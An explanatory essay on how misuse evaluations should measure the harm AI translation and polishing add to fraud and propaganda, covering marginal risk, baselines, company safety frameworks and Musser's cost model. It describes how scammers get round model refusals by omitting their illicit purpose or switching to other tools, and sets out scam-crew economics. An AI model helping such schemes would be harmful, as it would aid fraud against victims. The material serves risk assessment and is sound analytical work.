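# AI Translation and Polishing in Misuse Evaluations: Measuring Harm Beyond Existing Tools

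## What translation and polishing do for an attacker, and what uplift means

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone do harm. With weapons, the worry is that the model supplies something the attacker could hardly get elsewhere. A model's contribution to fraud and propaganda is harder to measure, because much of what fraudsters and propagandists want from a chatbot is ordinary language work. They want it to translate a message or to polish one they have written, which means correcting and smoothing the text. Other software did both jobs, though imperfectly, long before chatbots existed.

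Suppose a scammer drafts an email in shaky English, asking a company's bookkeeper to pay an invoice into a new account. He has a chatbot fix the grammar and sends the result, and the bookkeeper pays. A grammar checker could have made most of the same corrections. If the bookkeeper would have paid after reading that version too, the chatbot made no difference to the loss, even though it produced the email that worked. An evaluator can't observe what would have happened with the grammar checker, so they have to estimate it.

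Scammers use chatbots to translate and polish their messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, which build a relationship with the victim over weeks of chat before asking for an investment. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, held from late 2024 on, every insider reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers routinely used it to polish and translate text and to draft replies from the chat history. Some pasted in machine translations and asked for a rewrite in a given style, such as "upper-class professional". The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so these interviews can't be used to estimate how common ChatGPT use is across the industry.

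### The terms

A *commodity capability* is something an AI model does that cheap, widely available tools already did, such as translation or grammar correction. *Uplift* here means the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from having a given tool. It is always relative to the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the tool.

Without a chatbot, the scammer might have used Google Translate, paid a bilingual student, targeted only victims who share his language, or given up. An evaluator cannot observe this counterfactual and so has to estimate it by choosing a *baseline*, the set of tools and resources that the attacker has in the comparison case. The baseline is an assumption, and two careful evaluators can choose different ones for the same counterfactual.

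*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with absolute risk, the total amount, which is harder to measure. The paper's examples of baselines include human performance on the task, the world at some earlier date, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. A chatbot that adds a lot of risk compared with a world without AI can add almost none if a competitor released something similar last month.

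Some definitions of uplift specify a baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, count only the ability to do harm that a user gains beyond what conventional tools, including search engines and commodity software, provide. Under that definition, the scammer's grammar checker is part of the baseline, and the open question is how good a substitute for the AI it was.

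### Language tools before late 2022

Machine translation is decades old. SYSTRAN, one of the first companies in the field, was founded in 1968 and did much of its work for the US Department of Defense. Google Translate opened to the public in April 2006. According to Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, its early versions relied on counts of how often words and short phrases occur in very large collections of text, and it switched to neural networks in 2016. Even before that switch, the service had more than 500 million users, supported 103 languages and translated over 100 billion words a day, according to Turovsky (2016), in *Ten years of Google Translate*. Turovsky also dates its feature for two-way spoken conversation to 2011.

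Grammar software has a similar history. Writer's Workbench, a set of Unix programs from the 1970s, flagged wordy and misused phrases. Grammatik did the same on home computers from 1981, and Microsoft decided in 1992 to build a grammar checker into Word. The free program LanguageTool followed in 2005 and Grammarly in 2009. By 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone with a browser could translate a message into about a hundred languages and clean up its English, mostly for free.

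The results had recognisable weaknesses, such as mistranslated idioms. In 2018, *Examining the Tip of the Iceberg* put one idiomatic sentence through Google's neural system, DeepL and the open-source OpenNMT, and all three got the idiom wrong. *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler, 2022) still called idioms "a major open problem", because translation systems tended to translate phrases like "under the weather" word by word, which can produce nonsense.

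Another weakness was register, the level of formality. Many languages have a formal and an informal "you", and a system that translates one sentence at a time can switch between them. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, trained such a system and used it to translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive film and television subtitles from English into Russian. Human annotators found 140 pairs (7%) in which each sentence was good by itself but the two did not work together. The breakdown of causes implies that about a quarter of those, or some 35 pairs, had a clash between the two forms of "you". Such clashes are rare, but at the same rate a conversation of 200 sentences would contain three or four, and a supposed lover who keeps going back to the formal "you" would seem odd.

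Live conversation was even harder. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, had 19 pairs of people chat by text through Google Translate, one writing English and the other Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. The pairs played roles such as landlord and tenant, and had to settle a disagreement and agree on a time to meet. Ten pairs did so in the roughly 20 minutes they had. No pairs worked without translation software, so we can't tell how many of the nine failures it caused. Interviews afterwards showed that errors were hardest to spot when the translation read smoothly. Several participants learned only in the interview that they had misunderstood part of the chat, though such cases were rare. When a message sounded curt or strange, participants found it hard to tell whether the other person meant it that way.

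Grammar checkers had a different limit, because a sentence can be free of errors and still sound foreign. *JFLEG* (2017), a collection of corrected learner English, was built around this gap. It separates minimal edits, which repair an error in a word or two, from fluency edits, which make a sentence read as if a competent native speaker wrote it. One learner's description of a trip "that I have recently been to and the place is Agra" illustrates the difference.

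In *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023), a conventional correction system left one sentence unchanged, while GPT-4 rewrote it as "This reminds me of a recent trip I took to Agra." Human raters gave the unchanged sentence a 3 and GPT-4's version a 10.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, compared the two products on 100 sentences by non-native writers. Grammarly scored higher on the standard automatic measure, 63.3 to 53.1, because that measure penalises any change that the human correctors did not make. When two annotators checked 20 of the sentences by hand, they found that Grammarly had missed 14 errors and ChatGPT 3. ChatGPT had also made 30 changes beyond the reference corrections, many of them plain rewording, while Grammarly had made 1. The test was not quite fair to Grammarly as a product, since Wu and colleagues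 accepted its corrections of outright errors but not its suggestions on clarity and delivery. Still, *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (2023) found the same pattern when it compared ChatGPT with Grammarly and two research systems. ChatGPT's corrections were the most fluent, and systems that departed further from minimal edits produced more fluent output.

Polishing is therefore only partly a commodity capability. In 2021, a cheap grammar checker could fix a missing article, but it could not make a whole paragraph sound like a native speaker from a chosen social class. Cheap tools have since improved. In December 2025, Google began using its Gemini models in Translate to handle idioms and slang, such as "stealing my thunder". A baseline of "free translation software" now means a modern AI model, unless the evaluator specifies an earlier year.

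### Where language enters an operation

A fraud conducted through written messages has roughly five steps. The attackers find targets, write to them, get the messages delivered, keep up the conversation with whoever answers, and collect the money.

Business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, fits this outline. The State of Indiana's *Business Email Compromise* fact sheet describes how attackers first study a company and its executives online. They then manipulate someone in the finance department by email or phone, supply false wiring instructions, and receive the transfer in an account they control. The manipulation can last days or weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

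Writing the messages and conversing with the target depend almost entirely on language. Finding targets depends on it a little, since somebody has to read the company's website. Delivery depends more on sending accounts, forged addresses and getting past spam filters. Collection depends more on bank accounts and people to move the money through them, and a chatbot that corrects grammar can't replace an account that has been frozen.

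Romance baiting depends much more on conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff handled the text conversations, from the first "wrong number" message until the victim trusted them. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. They were part of the remaining 13%, which also covered management, laundering and technical work. The 87% is a share of the workforce, not of the difficulty. Insiders described the final extraction as too important to leave to ordinary workers or to automation.

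An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift public opinion. Its operators write material, post it, and try to reach and persuade an audience. Language matters for the writing and the persuading, where a clumsy idiom may reveal that the author is foreign. Posting requires accounts that the platform has not removed, and reaching an audience requires followers, advertising or luck with a recommendation algorithm. An evaluator can express uplift to a fraud in dollars, but an influence operation has no final payment to count, so the evaluator needs to measure changed opinion or, failing that, a proxy such as views.

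In both kinds of operation, one step may be a *bottleneck*, meaning it limits the output of the whole operation, so improving the other steps adds little. Whether help with language increases harm depends on whether language is part of the bottleneck.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up, and chosen to be easy. A crew sends 100,000 messages, and 0.1% of recipients reply, which makes 100 replies. The crew has the staff to handle only 50 conversations, so half the replies go unanswered. Of the people it does talk to, 10% pay $2,000 each. Five people pay, and the crew takes $10,000. As a formula:

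takings = (replies or capacity, whichever is smaller) × 10% × $2,000

Now suppose the crew uses a chatbot to polish its opening message. Even if replies double to 200, the crew can still handle only 50 conversations and still takes $10,000. If the chatbot translates the chats instead, workers no longer have to wait for the one colleague who writes the victims' language. If that doubles capacity to 100 conversations, ten people pay and the crew takes $20,000.

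| Case | Replies | Capacity | People who pay | Takings | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 50 | 5 | $10,000 | | |
| Polishing doubles replies | 200 | 50 | 5 | $10,000 | $0 | 1 |
| Translation doubles capacity | 100 | 100 | 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| Both | 200 | 100 | 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 |

The last two columns express uplift as a difference and as a ratio. The difference is the takings with the chatbot minus the baseline takings, and the ratio is the takings with the chatbot divided by the baseline takings. The two measures can rank the same cases differently. A crew ten times as large in every respect would also have a ratio of 2 from translation, but a difference of $100,000. For a crew that could take nothing without the chatbot, the difference is still a dollar amount, but the ratio has no finite value because the baseline is zero.

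Polishing adds no revenue in this table only because staff time limits how many conversations the crew can handle. If the crew could handle 200 conversations, the extra replies from polishing would bring in another $20,000. The example also fixes the share of people who pay at 10%, and a real crew might do better. The operators that Gressel and colleagues describe screen people early for wealth and loneliness, so a crew with 200 replies could pick the most promising 50. Language errors may also affect who replies.

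So far the comparison has been with a crew that had no translation tool. Suppose the free translation software of 2021 would have let the same crew handle 80 conversations, with more misunderstandings and more time spent sorting them out. Eight people would have paid a total of $16,000. The chatbot's translation adds $4,000 over that baseline, a ratio of 1.25, and $0 over a rival chatbot that translates equally well, a ratio of 1. The victims' actual loss is $20,000 whichever baseline is used.

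## The case for counting only what existing tools could not do

In the invented example, the crew takes $20,000 using a chatbot's translations and would have taken $16,000 using the free translation software of 2021. On one view, an evaluator should attribute only the $4,000 difference to the chatbot. The victims did lose the other $16,000, but no safeguard on the chatbot could have prevented that loss, because without the chatbot the crew would have gone back to its old software and eight of the ten victims would still have paid.

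People who hold this view worry that the larger figure could lead a developer to put its effort in the wrong place. A developer that believes its translations cost victims $20,000 will put staff and money into stopping them, and at best it will prevent a fifth of that loss. The same effort might prevent more of the loss elsewhere in the operation, for instance at the bank that receives the payments.

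The larger figure also makes it easier to justify refusing honest users. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a chatbot gets 10 million requests a day to translate or polish a message, and 1,000 of them come from scammers. A filter that catches 90% of the scammers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones would stop 900 scam requests and about 100,000 honest ones, or 111 honest requests for every scam. Many of the blocked scammers would then paste their draft into another tool. If four in five of the 900 get a text that works just as well, the filter prevents only 180 scam messages and blocks more than 550 honest requests for each.

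Much of that burden would fall on people who write in a second language, because they have the most use for translation and polishing. A better filter would help, but the text contains little that would distinguish honest requests from abusive ones. An honest supplier who has changed banks and a scammer send a bookkeeper much the same email, asking for payment into a new account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report on accounts that the company had banned, places translation in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to patterns in an account's behavior than to single requests.

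### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this way of thinking into a six-step procedure for assessing the misuse risk of open foundation models. These are large general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. The procedure is for assessing how much risk they add to what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. An evaluator could apply the six steps to the invoice scam as follows.

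1. Identify the threat: who the attacker is, what resources they have and how the attack would run. A lone scammer with shaky English gains more from a chatbot than a state agency with its own translators.
2. Establish the existing risk. Invoice fraud was common before chatbots, and the evaluator needs to know how common.
3. Establish the existing defences. These include spam filters and laws, and in this case a bookkeeper who phones the supplier before paying.
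4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3. The model may only duplicate a risk that people already face, or existing defences may already deal with what it adds.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They can change their methods, and AI models may help them do it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

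For help with language, much depends on the third step. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters that catch spear phishing, which can work whether a person or a model wrote the message. A filter that blocks an email because of the sender's address will still block it if a model improves the grammar.

Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers have long had programs for this, including fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Defenders use the same programs to find and repair flaws first. Both sides already had automated tools before open models, and Kapoor and colleagues expect defenders to continue to have the better ones.

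They then graded seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps. Two of the seven cover text-based fraud and propaganda. Julian Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual messages to more than 600 British members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. Micah Musser's 2023 paper models how much money propagandists could save by using language models. In the table, "addressed" includes both full and partial marks.

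| Step | Hazell (spear phishing) | Musser (disinformation) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | addressed | addressed |
| Existing risk | addressed | addressed |
| Existing defences | absent | absent |
| Evidence of marginal risk | absent | absent |
| Ease of defence | addressed | addressed |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | absent | addressed |

The studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons were also rated "absent" for evidence of marginal risk. The three studies that offered at least some evidence were about cloned voices and sexual images.

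When the paper came out, one reader objected to the grade for Hazell, saying that Hazell had shown models helping to scale up spear phishing significantly. The authors replied that Hazell had shown models helping to write the messages. They said nobody had shown that the messages would get past spam filters and other defences, or that open models were more dangerous than closed ones, whose developers might also see nothing wrong with an innocent-looking email. The reader accepted this but still expected AI-written messages to get through at least as well as manual ones, since more thought could go into each. The authors said it was quite possible that AI-written messages were more effective, and that they made no claim about it.

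They made a stronger claim about safeguards. The harmful part of a phishing email is the link or the attachment, and the model usually sees neither. A model that refused to write any personal, persuasive email would constantly turn away marketers. The reader answered that a company running a closed service can see a user's whole history and compare it with other users'. OpenAI describes its own practice in similar terms.

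Only the first of the two gaps bears on grammar and translation, because whether either kind of model adds anything to Google Translate is a separate question from whether open models are riskier than closed ones. A grade of "absent" means that a study did not show a marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete assessment doesn't make a study flawed. An evaluator who then enters zero for the marginal risk has decided who bears the burden of proof, which the framework leaves open. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that the framework has no way of weighing a model's benefits against its risks, so the case about second-language writers needs a separate argument.

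### How companies apply the idea

Several AI companies make a similar comparison in their safety frameworks, the documents that define which dangers would lead them to hold back a model. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Amazon's, in its section on weapons of mass destruction, is whether a model gives material help beyond what published research and existing tools such as internet search provide. The same model could meet one standard but not the other. A chatbot that doubles a scam crew's income does not uniquely enable the scam, because the crew was already running it. But if a standard like Amazon's were applied to fraud, the chatbot's contribution could still count as material help.

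OpenAI has applied the idea to attackers it has caught. It reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that these actors repeatedly added AI to the way they already worked. One group had used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. According to OpenAI, the model gave the group no "novel offensive capabilities", and the group mostly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". OpenAI also judged that everything a Russian-speaking malware developer got from the model was available from several public sources.

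Those statements are about hacking cases. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" across all the cases it had disrupted, according to Scripps News.

OpenAI can read the attackers' prompts, which outsiders can't, so its account of what they asked for deserves some weight. It is less able to judge what difference ChatGPT's answers made, and it has an interest in the conclusion. In the malware developer's case, it wrote that it could not independently verify anything done outside its platform, and it had no similar group working without ChatGPT for comparison.

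Even if the statement is right, it doesn't establish how much the chatbot helped, because "incremental efficiency" could describe a gain of 2% or of 100%. The invented crew could translate its chats before it had a chatbot, so it gained speed but no new capability. Its takings still doubled against a baseline with no translation tool.

Results would be better evidence about harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns. People in one of them asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across several social media platforms. OpenAI judged the campaigns by their reach and found that most of the posts it had identified drew little or no visible engagement. This low engagement is evidence about harm whether or not the automation was new to the people who asked for it.

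### Rules about what a model may polish

OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. Under the rule "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content", a model should translate, paraphrase, summarise or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would normally decline to produce such text itself. In one example, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether weed is legal and where to get it, and the model should just translate the question.

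OpenAI gives two reasons. The user already has the text, so transforming it adds very little risk. And many tools without advanced AI can do jobs such as encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation.

The first reason suits some texts better than others. A drug recipe is dangerous mostly because of the information in it, which the user already has. A scam email does its damage only when somebody else reads it, and how well it reads may decide whether that person pays. So for scam messages the rule depends mostly on the second reason, which holds for only some of what the rule allows. OpenAI's examples of jobs that other tools can do leave out paraphrasing and improving grammar. The omission may mean nothing, since the list is not meant to be complete, but chatbots did clearly better than older software at rewording.

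Under the rule, the model may use only what the user has provided, so it should not fill in missing parts of forbidden material or correct instructions for doing something harmful. Under a separate rule, the model must refuse once a user reveals an illicit purpose, even when asked only to improve the user's own plans. If the purpose is unclear and nothing else forbids the request, the model should assume good intentions and help, without first questioning the user about their motives.

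Under these rules, the model should help the scammer who pastes in his invoice email and asks for better English. It should refuse if he adds that the invoice is fake, so he will presumably learn to leave that out. OpenAI accepts that rules for the model can't do much here, because a scam depends on how somebody uses the text afterwards. It says it deals with scamming mainly at the level of the whole system, which can include monitoring for unusual activity and blocking requests.

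This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* entries for those revisions list no change to the rule on transforming text, though both mention small edits without describing them.

### The helper who knows

Most people would blame a getaway driver who knew what he was helping with, even if the gang had another driver ready. By the same reasoning, a model that knowingly polishes a scam email seems to take part in the fraud, and so does the company that lets it, even if a grammar checker would have done just as well. An evaluation that records zero for such a case appears to leave out something important.

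OpenAI's rules agree with the objection about conduct. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume, so as to buy enough explosives. The model should refuse. If a user asks for the volume of such a bomb and shows no intention of building one, the model should work it out:

volume = (4/3) × π × 1³ ≈ 4.19 cubic metres

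The formula is in any school geometry book, so the refusal prevents almost nothing. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse what the user is doing. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, also allows a model to refuse help that the user could easily get elsewhere. It lists counterfactual impact as one factor among several, alongside the likelihood and severity of the harm.

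People who would count only what existing tools could not do can accept this objection. They can say that an evaluation estimates how much harm would disappear if the model lacked the capability, and that whether to help a self-declared fraudster is a separate question about how the model should behave. A developer can have the model refuse the fraudster and still record a marginal harm of zero. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the zero as permission to help. The objection also applies only to a minority of scammers, since most don't announce themselves and a model can't knowingly help with a scam it has no way to detect.

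The reply assumes that a substitute was available, but often an evaluator can say only that this was likely. Suppose the bookkeeper pays $10,000, and there is a 30% chance that without the chatbot the scammer would have given up or sent something that failed. Then the expected marginal harm is 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000. The possibility that he could have used another tool is a reason to discount the loss, but it justifies discounting it entirely only if it is certain that he would have used one and that it would have worked.

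### The same function, done better

Another objection is that two products can differ greatly in how well they perform the same function, such as translation or grammar correction. A 2021 grammar checker and a chatbot both correct English, but the comparisons with Grammarly suggested that the chatbot usually catches more errors and writes more naturally. An evaluator who excludes every function that some older tool also performed would not count these differences.

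OpenAI's reports describe attackers who cared about the differences between ChatGPT and existing tools. A group that wrote phishing emails in three languages often asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone, use regional vocabulary, or add references to specific institutions, none of which a spell-checker does. The group was not always careful, though, and left implausible contact details in some of its signatures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that scammers had used ChatGPT for messages that might be "more engaging and less obviously non-native than traditional scams". That describes a better product, but "might be" shows that OpenAI was guessing how readers would react.

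The best reply is to count harm instead of functions. In the invented example, the old software and the chatbot both translate, so counting new functions would miss the $4,000 that the chatbot's better translation brings in. This argument started from the principle that harm which would have happened anyway shouldn't be attributed to the model. That principle supports counting the $4,000, because the old software would not have brought it in.

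Kapoor and colleagues count this way themselves. They note that people have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, but they conclude that open models add considerable risk, partly because a model adapted to one person's likeness makes this much easier for someone without image-editing skills. They also point to incidents in which people had already used open models this way.

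With that amendment, the view still holds despite the objection, but evaluators can no longer dismiss language help just because Google Translate exists. They have to measure how much better the chatbot's version works on the people who receive it. For the invoice scam, that means comparing how often bookkeepers fall for the grammar-checked email and the chatbot's email. Neither Hazell nor Musser ran such a comparison.

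## The case for counting lower cost and wider access

People who hold a second view argue that an old function can do new harm when it becomes cheaper, faster or better, or when it reaches people who lacked it, and they want evaluators to count that harm. Suppose bookkeepers fall for the grammar-checked email and the chatbot's email equally often. A comparison of the two emails would show no uplift, but the chatbot could still increase the harm by letting the scammer write fifty emails in the time he used to spend on one, or by letting somebody who knows no English commit the same fraud.

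Wider access is easy to overlook. Suppose there are 100 would-be invoice scammers who speak little English. With the tools of 2021, ten of them write well enough to make a living defrauding English-speaking companies, and each steals $20,000 a year. A chatbot helps these ten steal 5% more, which adds $10,000 a year. It also makes the fraud worthwhile for ten less skilled scammers, who steal $10,000 each and add $100,000. An evaluator who tests the chatbot only on working scammers will count only the $10,000. The $100,000 is too high if the newcomers take money that the first ten would have stolen anyway, or if they gave up some other fraud to do this one.

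### OpenAI's "net new" criterion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a test that fits this view. OpenAI uses the framework to decide which capabilities to measure before a major release and which need special safeguards. It tracks a capability most closely when the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, OpenAI can measure the capability, and the harm is severe, either immediate or beyond remedy, and "net new".

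An outcome is net new if people could not achieve it without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI specifies that this includes outcomes that could not otherwise be achieved "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

AI translation can fail a test that counts only new functions but pass one that also counts lower cost and wider access. If it lets a scammer chat with a victim in a language he doesn't speak, it does what Google Translate already allowed in 2021. If it lets twenty scammers who speak no Portuguese keep up 2,000 Portuguese conversations at once in a consistent tone, it does something that probably no crew of that size could have afforded in 2021. Both examples involve AI translation, but only the second specifies the number of conversations and who is running them.

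One weakness of the criterion is that almost anything meets it if an evaluator describes the outcome narrowly enough. If a chatbot cuts the cost of a scam email from two cents to one, an evaluator can describe one-cent scam emails as a newly possible outcome. OpenAI doesn't state how large a drop in cost has to be. A reasonable rule would be to count a drop only if it changes what attackers do, such as how many people they write to or which countries they target. The problem seldom matters within OpenAI's framework, because the severity criterion already excludes small harms.

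### Why language help still falls outside the framework

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The hypothetical crew that translates its chats takes $20,000, so even $100 billion in damage would require five million such crews. Fraud that relies on translation can therefore be net new and still fall far below the framework's threshold. OpenAI set the threshold high to keep attention on the worst risks, and it says its other safeguards cover many harms below that level.

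Influence operations are harder to place because they have no stolen money to compare with that bar. The framework's first version tracked persuasion as a category. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria. It did not address each of the five criteria, but its explanation points to the definition of severe harm. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, that it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

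OpenAI gives scale more weight in cybersecurity. A model reaches the framework's "High" level there if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Part of the danger OpenAI describes is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. The company therefore accepts that an increase in an existing kind of harm can justify safeguards if the total is large enough.

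A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. For the first three, OpenAI defines tiers of capability and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. It has no such tiers for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may address the risks better than testing models beforehand.

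Monitoring can catch an influence operation, but it doesn't measure how much cheaper the model made the operation. Fraud also fits poorly in this framework, because OpenAI's examples of manipulation are all political and the losses from a thousand separate scams don't come from a single incident, even if one model helped with all of them.

### Where the claim about writing came from

The idea that the need for human writers limits misuse is older than ChatGPT. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers listed spam, phishing and misinformation among the possible misuses. They thought many such activities depended on people to write good enough text, and that a model could remove this bottleneck. They had also watched forums where people discuss fraud and misinformation, and found no successful use of GPT-2. One reason for doubt was that a bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time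 still needs a person to check its posts, which limits how far an operation can grow.

At a 2020 workshop, some experts thought that human labour might still cost less than GPT-3 for producing propaganda, while others thought the opposite, according to *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023).

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a detailed forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, after an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They described cost as one of the limits on who can run a campaign. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, give an advantage to firms that sell propaganda as a service, and make campaigns easier to expand. They also expected propagandists who know little of their audience's language or culture to write better text.

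Their examples suggest that a model's text can matter without being better than a person's. In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the other half. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others. Measured by quality alone, the uplift would be zero or negative, even though a model can write thousands of such emails with far less labour. In another case, a single medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people.

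Goldstein and colleagues called their task "inherently speculative", but they included a short calculation of when a model would save money. Musser, one of the co-authors, expanded it into a full cost model.

### Musser's cost model

Musser compares two ways of producing short social media posts. In the first, people write every post. In the second, a language model writes drafts, and people approve or reject them, sometimes after a light edit. The comparison uses five variables.

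| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | cost of running the language model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 1 |

A post written by a person costs w/L. Reviewing one draft costs w/(αL), and producing it costs IC. If only a share p of the drafts is usable, the team needs 1/p drafts for each post that it publishes. The language model therefore saves money when

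(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L

Running the model costs little compared with wages, so dropping IC simplifies the condition to α > 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, reviewing a draft has to be more than four times as fast as writing one.

The wages and writing speeds come from press reports about Russian operations, including one where staff had to write 200 comments a shift. The evidence for the range of α is weaker, since Musser had to take it from studies of programmers who use AI to write code.

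Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, using the language model began to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, and 95% of the estimates lay between 12% and 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million on average, though the estimates ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some real campaigns are that large. Musser estimates from data Twitter released for 2018 to 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia posted 15 million tweets or more, as did those linked to Saudi Arabia and those linked to Turkey.

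These figures use 2023 model prices. Today's prices vary by model, but no price cut could save more than switching to a free model. The table below shows the cost of the 10-million-post campaign, recalculated with the averages implied by Musser's ranges: 44 cents to write a post, 8.9 cents to review a draft and 1.2 cents to generate one. The last row instead uses GPT-4's 2023 price, about a quarter of a cent per post.

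| Case | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 44.0¢ | $4.40 million | |
| People review drafts, 75% usable, 2023 prices | 13.4¢ | $1.34 million | $3.06 million |
| The same, with a free model | 11.8¢ | $1.18 million | $3.22 million |
| Free model, every draft usable | 8.9¢ | $0.89 million | $3.52 million |
| No human review, GPT-4 at its 2023 price | 0.24¢ | $0.02 million | $4.38 million |

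Cheaper models barely change the result. Even free drafts would save only another $164,000, because most of the remaining cost is the reviewers' wages. Reliability matters more, because an operator who trusted the model enough to skip the review would pay about $24,000 for text that costs $4.4 million to write by hand. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would still want a person to check the posts. Today's models are much more reliable, so the last row, with no review, is more realistic than it was then.

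A saving causes harm only if someone uses it. The propagandist could keep the $3.06 million or spend the original $4.4 million on more than three times as many posts. Musser's model does not estimate what effect the extra posts would have.

It also compares the language model with people writing by hand, which is the wrong baseline for a commodity capability. Suppose a propagandist has 10 million posts in Russian and wants them in English, and a human translator costs as much per post as a writer. Suppose also that the free software of 2021 would have produced a usable translation 40% of the time (an invented figure). By Musser's formula, each usable post would then have cost about 22 cents with that software. The newer model saves $3.06 million compared with human translators, but only about $870,000 compared with the free software.

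All of this assumes that the reviewer reads English well. An operator without such a reviewer can't tell a good translation from a bad one and has to post whatever the software produces. More reliable translation software may be worth much more to that operator than the saving in wages.

Musser also notes that the model leaves out improvements in quality, although stilted language and mistranslated idioms have often helped investigators recognise fake accounts. The model also assumes that propagandists try to save money. Some may work in agencies where a larger staff brings more influence, and others may keep doing what they are used to. Faked videos remained a minor part of Russia's operations for years, although some analysts in the 2010s had expected a wave of them.

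Musser also estimated how much of the saving a developer could remove by detecting propagandists and closing their accounts. If the propagandist's only alternative is writing by hand, good enough detection removes all of it. But if the propagandist can download an open model that is 90% as reliable, and both models produce usable drafts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Beyond that point, the propagandist switches to the open model. Someone who holds the second view can count the full saving as an effect of language models in general and still accept that one company's safeguards would prevent little of it.

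### A recent case from hacking

Supporters of this view can point to hacking as a real case of old methods becoming more dangerous as they get cheaper. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers used software meant for testing an organisation's defences, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them.

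Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The NCSC still called the result "an uplift in capability". The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. An evaluator who counted only new functions would have scored this software at zero while organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks.

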